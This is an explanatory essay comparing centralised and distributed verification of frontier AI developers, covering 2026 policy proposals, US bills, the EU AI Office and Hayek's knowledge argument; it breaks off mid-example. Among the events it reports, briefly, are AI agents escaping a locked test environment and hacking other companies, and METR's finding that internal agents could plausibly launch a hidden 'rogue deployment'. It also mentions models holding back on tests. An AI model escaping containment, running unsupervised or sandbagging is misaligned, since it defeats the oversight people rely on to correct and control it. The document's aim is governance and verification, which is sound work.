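# Centralised versus distributed verification of frontier AI development

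## What verifying frontier AI development involves

Verifying frontier AI development means checking whether another party's claims about building the most capable AI systems are true and whether it has kept its commitments. A company might state how much computing power it used to build a model, or promise that its staff will not use a new model until it passes certain tests. Outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust, because the company holds the records that would confirm or refute them.

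Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about who should verify frontier AI development. In a centralised arrangement, one or very few agencies gather information from all the leading companies and judge it. In a distributed arrangement, several bodies divide the work, or companies publish their evidence for anyone to examine, and no one holds all the information or has sole authority. The choice between them depends largely on how much a central body could learn. A few competing firms hold most of the relevant knowledge, some of it is hard to put into words, and it goes out of date quickly.

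Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies that test models, sometimes before their public release. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) is an independent research organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do and reviews developers' own risk reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how outside audits of frontier developers should be conducted.

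### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI companies made a series of disclosures that alarmed their own staff. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) lists several. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

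That same month, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. Competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement had 1,171 signatories at one point, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 4 August it had more than 1,300, according to the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier”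 Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. He described the evaluators as the step that makes any promise to slow down verifiable, and immediately committed Anthropic to admitting them. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would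 admit them too.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the call for a slowdown by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Sacks and Amodei want very different things, but both need a way to tell whether a company that announced a slowdown has slowed down. The companies also need this evidence about their rivals, because each would be safer if all of them slowed down but worse off if it slowed down alone.

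Later proposals were more concrete but had the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that labs adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, and said that labs rarely share such data. Because each lab measures its own loss, anyone relying on such a limit has to trust the lab's figure or find a way to check it.

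### Verification, evaluation, audit and enforcement

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Evaluation does not require a claim to check. For example, a laboratory can measure how well a model finds software flaws simply to find out. An audit is broader and can include both verification and evaluation. A qualified outside party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier developers, the paper adds that the auditor needs deep access to non-public information. Enforcement is separate from these activities, and means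 that someone with the power to do so fines a company, blocks a release or withdraws a licence.

A verifier can confirm a developer's claim and still reject the argument for it, as a case from early 2026 shows. Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. The company based this mainly on its own survey of 16 staff about whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. For example, the lowest answer the survey offered on the crucial question covered every probability below 50 percent, so choosing it did not show that the probability was very low. METR relied instead on its own tests of the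 model, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Whether this was an audit depends on how strictly one uses the word. METR examined one section of one report, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company as a whole. However, they count an earlier METR review of another Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The review was not enforcement, because METR had no power over Anthropic. Under the terms of the pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not.

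Researchers who study agreements between states ask for less than confirmation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The aim is to make lying hard to get away with, which is a matter of degree. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the checking should not compromise the AI system's security or expose the developer's proprietary information. This conflicts with the deep access that Brundage and colleagues want, and much of the technical work in the field tries to reduce that conflict.

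Testing a company's public products avoids the conflict, but it leaves out too much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such tests miss systems that a developer runs only in private, and that people may need to know how a developer trained a model as well as how the model behaves.

### Four functions of oversight

Overseeing a developer involves four jobs. The first is to gather information by collecting records, running tests or interviewing staff. The second is to set the standard for compliance, and the third is to judge whether the information shows that the developer meets it. The fourth is to act on the result, whether by withholding chips, delaying a release or just warning the public.

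A company that sets the standard for its own audit could decide much of the result in advance. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on the computing power that companies may spend on improving their models. Applying the limit requires a definition of which activities count. The simplest definition would cover all of a company's work. It would be very hard to game, but it would leave the company no way to put its remaining computing power into safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some safety work and some product development, and would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than exempt a harmful one.

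Judging evidence can also be separated from gathering it. In November 2026 METR reviewed a later Anthropic risk report, with access to a private version and extensive other non-public data, so it could judge much of the same evidence as the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had written.

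Each of the four jobs can go to one body or to many, independently of the others. Brundage and colleagues model their division of labour on financial auditing. Several private auditors would gather and judge the information, while government would set baseline rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. In a scheme described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider, the company that supplies data-centre capacity, would check the notification before granting access to the chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the jobs its chips run, sort them into work that improves capabilities and work that does not, and publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the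 breakdown.

| Arrangement | Who gathers | Who sets the standard | Who judges | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Several private auditors | Government, for baseline rules | The same auditors | Government, as a backstop |
| Reporting of large training runs (UN Scientific Advisory Board) | Developers and compute providers | A government or an international body | Compute providers, for the notification | Compute providers, by refusing access |
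| Published compute breakdown (Dean and Larsen) | The developer | Whoever defines capabilities work | A third-party auditor, and any reader | Regulators, if the law penalises false reports |
| Review of Anthropic's August report (METR) | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic |

Verification involves separate jobs, and calling a whole arrangement "centralised" does not specify which of them are centralised. A government could keep the power to block a release and leave all the inspecting to private firms, or it could run one large inspectorate and publish all its findings for others to judge. One drawback of dividing the jobs is that a regulator who reads an auditor's summary instead of the logs has to trust that the auditor noticed what mattered and was free to report it.

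### Three claims and who could confirm them

Some claims are much harder to verify than others. A frontier developer might plausibly make any of the three below, which differ in who holds the relevant knowledge and what form it takes.

The claim "This training run used fewer than 10^26 operations" concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer has logs of the jobs it ran, and if it rents its chips, the compute provider has usage records too. A meter can also measure the power the hardware draws. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few properties that outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

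Even here the records are not enough, because someone has to decide which jobs belong to "this training run". In December 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 operations. The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that only a further clarification on Twitter established that the figure included the later training stages as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the company's strongest models could have used more, since the claim covered only "most" models. A meter in a data centre would not have shown which training stages the figure included or whether the strongest models exceeded it.

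The claim that a model is safe to use inside the company matters because developers use their strongest models internally, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. The evidence for this claim consists of test results, logs of what the company's AI agents did, the code and coverage of the systems that monitor them, and the training data and methods. Almost all of it belongs to the developer, but outsiders can get access to some of it when the developer agrees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running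 on their own without human knowledge.

Even a checker with access to every file might be unable to confirm that a model is safe. That requires a standard for what counts as safe, and no unit of measurement supplies one. Some of the necessary knowledge may also not exist anywhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify even for their developers, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough.

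"AI has not sped up our research beyond a stated limit" is probably the hardest of the three claims to verify. It compares the actual pace of research with the pace the company would have managed without AI, and nobody has a record of the second. The available evidence is indirect: scores of successive models, compute budgets, headcounts, and researchers' impressions of how much the tools help them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began reporting how much of its research and development AI performs. That share is easier to track, but it doesn't measure the speed-up, because AI could do much of the work while something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, limited the overall pace.

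Staff impressions are hard to weigh as evidence. In the survey of 16 Anthropic employees, five at first gave answers that implied a higher chance of the model replacing an entry-level researcher, and the company then followed up with them by direct message. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may feel pushed towards reassuring answers in such conversations. METR, which has run controlled trials on developers' productivity, also doubted that employees can judge the effect of AI on their work at all. Yet researchers who use the tools every day may know things about them that aren't in any log, and a checker who dismissed their judgement would lose that knowledge.

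METR made the most thorough attempt so far to measure this kind of speed-up, over 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and it tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the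 benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If Anthropic had promised to keep that acceleration below a factor of two, whether it had kept the promise would depend on which analysis was used.

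## The case for one central authority

METR could examine developers' internal models only because the companies agreed to it. Supporters of a central authority see this dependence on consent as the main weakness of current oversight. A public body with statutory powers could demand documents, question staff under oath and fine a company that refused.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other advocacy groups made this case in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

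A body with such powers could also compare companies. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell when METR included other companies' models, so one company's data can mislead even a careful assessor. An agency that received the same records from every developer could include unreleased models in that comparison, and would notice if one company's safety tests were much easier than another's. It could also use classified information, such as which weaknesses foreign hackers are trying to exploit. Companies have to guess at this when they design their own tests.

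A single standard would ease the competitive pressure that discourages any company from slowing down alone, at least among companies under the authority's jurisdiction. It would also stop companies from gaining an advantage by choosing a lenient auditor.

There are also few companies to supervise. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposed framework for federal testing and counted roughly five frontier labs. At that scale, it argued, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from scratch. But it also found that the framework would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release without giving it the power to block one, and would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to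 keep up. This is why many supporters of central testing also want the tester, or the government behind it, to be able to stop a release.

### Amodei's aviation model

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

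In the June essay, Amodei anticipates the objection that regulators often lack the information they need. He thought this was a good reason for restraint in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported laws that only required disclosure. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview found long-hidden flaws in widely used software, because a regulator could now know what to test for. His evidence is much stronger for cybersecurity than for the other areas. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come soon after.

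Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would publish summaries of their test results, a safety framework, a report on each frontier model and regular reports on their overall risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the risk reports would be due at least every six months and that developers would have to notify the agency of serious security incidents within 15 days. Each developer would also hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, under a system of ratings and assignments meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

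This scheme is less centralised than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Only the government could block a model, but Amodei was content for either a public agency or authorised private organisations to do the testing.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the plan from finished models to how companies build them. It listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people setting the pace), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

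The November plan requires far more information than the June one. To enforce a 60-day wait, an authority has to know when a company finished a much stronger model and whether its engineers or AI agents used that model during the wait. Tests of the finished product cannot show either. Someone would have to read the logs of internal use or work on site at the company. This is presumably why the five principles include embedded evaluators.

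### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis published a different plan in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the US brokerage industry, that polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis hoped the new body would be running before the end of the year.

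The standards body that Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has called for would write its own benchmarks for sensitive capabilities such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that it would also test whether users could get around a model's safeguards, and would cover American and foreign models, both open and closed. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

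According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis wanted a body that began with voluntary cooperation. The Hassabis plan is quicker to set up because companies can begin voluntarily before Congress acts. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, listed Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a Bloomberg report that the White House was soon reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

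However, the comparison with FINRA makes the early version of the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA can fine or expel a brokerage firm, and firms that deal with the public generally have to belong. A developer could stop sending models to a voluntary body if it disliked the results. The 30-day window also opens only when a company intends to release a model, so the body would not see models that the company keeps for its own research. The industry would also be paying its own overseer, which might therefore come to serve the companies it oversees.

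### An international agency

The best-known proposal for international oversight is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. An international authority would oversee any AI project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. The three suggested tracking compute and energy use as a practical starting point.

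States report their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors count it, seal it and take samples to check the report. If the figures don't add up, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot itself punish anyone. A central inspectorate can also miss undeclared work. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it provide more information and allow inspectors into more places.

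An AI agency of this kind would want the equivalent of a materials inventory, recording who owns advanced chips, where they are and which large training runs use them. It would also need access to models, because counting chips does not show what a model can do. Governments are unlikely to share their most sensitive intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons with an inspectorate that employs their rivals' citizens, so the agency would mostly lose this advantage of a national regulator. But it could cover companies in China, which no American regulator can inspect.

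### The powers of the EU AI Office

The European Union already has a central authority with legal powers over frontier models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which the Commission does through its AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

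The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

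These powers are stronger than those any US agency has over AI models specifically, but a company does not need a licence to release a model in Europe, and the Commission intervenes afterwards. The rules centre on models that companies place on the EU market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a model that an American company uses only internally.

### What the US government already does

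The United States has no dedicated AI regulator. Its central oversight comes from an executive order and from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, lets companies offer covered frontier models to the government for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before planned release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration has not published the framework for carrying it out, and the thresholds for covered models are classified.

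On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts both cases and describes the result as licensing in practice.

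These cases are mixed evidence for central authority. They show that a government can stop a frontier model from being used without a new law. But export controls exist to restrict what reaches foreigners. They contain no general test of whether a model is safe, so a developer could not tell from the rules what its next model would have to do to pass.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives too (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can compel evidence that METR has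 to request, and use it to check whether a company misled its customers about safety. This verifies a company's claims, usually after the event, but would not show whether an unreleased model was dangerous. Deception would also be harder to prove against a company that had promised nothing.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills would put federal oversight of frontier AI into statute. One is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill (H.R. 9925) that LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee. Another is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent on 29 September 2026. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reported from Warner's office in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

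Warner had also introduced a differently titled bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) adds to the confusion, because two other senators introduced it exactly a year before Cruz's objection. The 2025 bill would require testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

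| Bill | Sponsor | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) | Hawley, with Blumenthal | Introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025 and sent to committee |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 | Warner | Put forward in the Senate in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and sent to committee |
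| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 | Warner | Failed to pass by unanimous consent on 29 September 2026, after Cruz objected |

The FRONTIER Act would divide the work between private assessors and the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary would license independent verification organisations. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would each have to retain one and show it unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Breaking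 an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

The definition of a frontier model in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may be a serious flaw. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. By Anthropic's account of its training compute, most of its 2026 models would probably fall outside the Act, though its strongest might not. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

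Warner's July bill avoids this problem because it defines a frontier model by its capabilities. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure could then test how the model affected their own systems. A Risk Board of officials and outside experts would determine which capabilities counted as dangerous. The NSA could advise the developer but not forbid the release. The minimum fine for breaking the access rule would be $100,000 a day, about 2 percent of average daily revenue for a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold.

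Senators also discussed a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiators' plans to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

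### Who checks the central body

The main danger of central oversight is that outsiders may be unable to tell whether the overseer is doing its job, as the current US arrangement shows. In August 2026 Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under freedom of information law to obtain the AI testing framework (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

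There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report on a model that finds software flaws might describe unfixed ones. If the government published its tests, a developer could train a model to pass them. Publishing a classified threshold might reveal what American intelligence knows about another country's weapons. Warner's own July bill would let its Risk Board meet in private to discuss classified information, software vulnerabilities and threats. It would also allow closed meetings about proprietary business information, but protecting commercial interests is a much weaker reason for secrecy.

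These reasons justify hiding the contents of a test, but they do not obviously justify hiding how many models the government has examined, which official made each decision, or what legal power that official used. Secrecy about the thresholds also undermines one of the main arguments for a central body, because companies that can't see the standard can't tell whether the government is applying it equally to their rivals. If the NSA does the testing, outsiders may suspect a conflict of interest, because an agency that gathers foreign intelligence could have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

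The FRONTIER Act would open part of the process to review. The Secretary of Commerce would have to explain a final order in writing and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked. The developer could then challenge the order in federal court, and Congress would receive every order. The Act would also make this process the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would probably rule out using export controls for that purpose.

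These protections mainly help a developer whose model the government has wrongly blocked. If the Secretary wrongly decided not to act on a verifier's warning, the developer would have no reason to complain, and there would be no order for Congress to read. But the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive some of the verifiers' reports and referrals, so a few officials outside the federal government might learn of the warning.

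## The argument that knowledge is too dispersed for a central body

A central body could have every legal power it needed, answer fully to courts and legislators, and still not know enough to do its job. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument, about economic planning, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Socialist economists such as Oskar Lange had proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, revising them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. Hayek replied that no board could have the knowledge this required, because that knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people.

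### What a centre cannot learn

Hayek distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might command the best of it, though someone would have to choose them. The other kind is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle this week. Society benefits from such knowledge only if the people who have it make the decisions that depend on it, or take an active part in them.

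Statistics don't solve the problem, because a central office has to compile them by lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Circumstances also change from day to day. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who needs only a little information from outside, which prices provide. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, although most of them never learn whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for the metal.

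In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek also warned that people who study complex social systems tend to treat whatever they can measure as important. He blamed the inflation of the 1970s on policies that relied on a measurable link between total demand and employment, and ignored a mismatch between workers and industries that nobody could measure. Many economists disputed that diagnosis, but the warning does not depend on it. Hayek thought observers could still predict general patterns. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can tell what kinds of moves to expect, but could not predict the winner among equally skilled players without knowing details such as how alert each one is at every moment.

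Some knowledge is hard to report even when the person who has it is willing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. Medical students can read about symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognise a disease by practising at the bedside under a teacher. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole while relying on the details. Turning attention to the details can spoil the performance.

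Polanyi accepted that careful study can identify some parts of a skill, and that an apprentice can pick up much of the rest by working beside an expert. An outside assessor who spent months inside an AI company might likewise learn to notice when a test result looks wrong, even if neither the assessor nor the company's researchers could write down how they do so. This is a reason to embed evaluators in companies rather than rely on written reports, and a central body could employ such evaluators as easily as a private one.

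### From economic planning to AI safety

In September 2026, Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, applied Hayek's ideas to AI in his City Journal article *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. He objected to proposals for moratoria, compulsory "kill switches", nalionalised labs and a licensing regime like that of the US Food and Drug Administration. He argued that these proposals reflect a belief that experts can solve alignment as if it were an equation. Alignment is the task of making AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. Thierer asked whose values the systems would follow and who would have the authority to impose them, and warned that alignment could become a pretext for political control of the economy.

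Thierer argues mainly against central control over how AI systems behave. Extending his argument to verification is an inference, and not an obvious one. Someone could agree that no official should choose a model's values and still want an official to check whether a company's incident report is true.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, comes closer to the problem of verification because he writes about what regulators can find out. He argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the local, fast-changing information that detailed rules require, so they have to guess where innovation is heading and write rules before the questions have settled. He prefers general law, such as fraud, contract and negligence. But a court hearing a fraud case has to establish whether the company's statement was true, and it can compel evidence to do so. His alternative to regulation therefore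 still includes verification by a public body, usually after the harm has occurred.

### Four premises about verification

A Hayekian argument against central verification needs something like these premises:

1. The knowledge needed to check frontier developers is scattered among many people in several companies.
2. Part of it is tacit, so those people cannot put it in a report.
3. It goes out of date before a central body can collect and examine it.
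4. Reporting to a body with power over them gives companies a reason to shape what they report.

The argument would conclude that a central body cannot reliably judge whether developers are keeping within their limits. Most of the argument comes from Hayek and Polanyi. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises Hayek's view that knowledge is dispersed, tied to particular situations and often too changeable to centralise. The argument's point about incentives has a different origin. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* attributes the failures of Soviet planning as much to incentives as to limits on computation, because people lied about output and gamed their targets.

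Scattered knowledge is a much smaller obstacle to verifying AI development than to planning the economy Hayek described. An economic planner would need information from millions of people, but a central verifier would deal with only a handful of frontier developers, and each already holds much of its knowledge centrally. Managers decide which projects get chips, scheduling software records the jobs that run on them, and staff keep their code in shared repositories. Hayek described monopoly as a "halfway house" between central planning and competition. Still, a company's records do not contain everything its employees know, and Anthropic relied on a staff survey for part of its risk report.

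How much tacit knowledge matters depends on the claim being verified. The number of operations in a training run is not tacit, but a suspicion that a model is holding back on a test might be, if it rests on a researcher's long experience with similar models.

Delay matters mainly for claims about the present. The amount of compute used in a finished training run doesn't change, however late the inspector arrives, but a judgement that a company's current models are safe can become outdated when the next model arrives. METR's November review, for example, covered the models of mid-July. Having inspectors permanently inside the company would shorten that delay.

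Companies have a reason to shape what they report to a central body, but they would have the same reason under private auditors or public disclosure, so this is a weak argument against centralisation in particular. A central body with the power to demand documents may even have an advantage, because it can ask for records the company made for its own use, such as job logs and invoices. Falsifying those could disrupt the company's work.

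### The bank examiner and the loan book

The argument also assumes that checking an activity takes about as much knowledge as running it. Banking is a good test of this. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings. She could not list all the cues, so an official in a distant capital could not make the decision for her.

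A bank examiner can check whether a bank verified its borrowers' incomes without deciding who gets a loan or learning why a manager trusted one borrower more than another. Suppose a bank with 10,000 loans says it confirmed every borrower's income. The examiner picks 200 files at random and looks for the tax returns or pay records. If the bank's staff had skipped the check on 2 percent of the loans, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be about 0.98 to the power of 200, which is less than 2 percent. That chance would be almost the same if the bank had a million loans.

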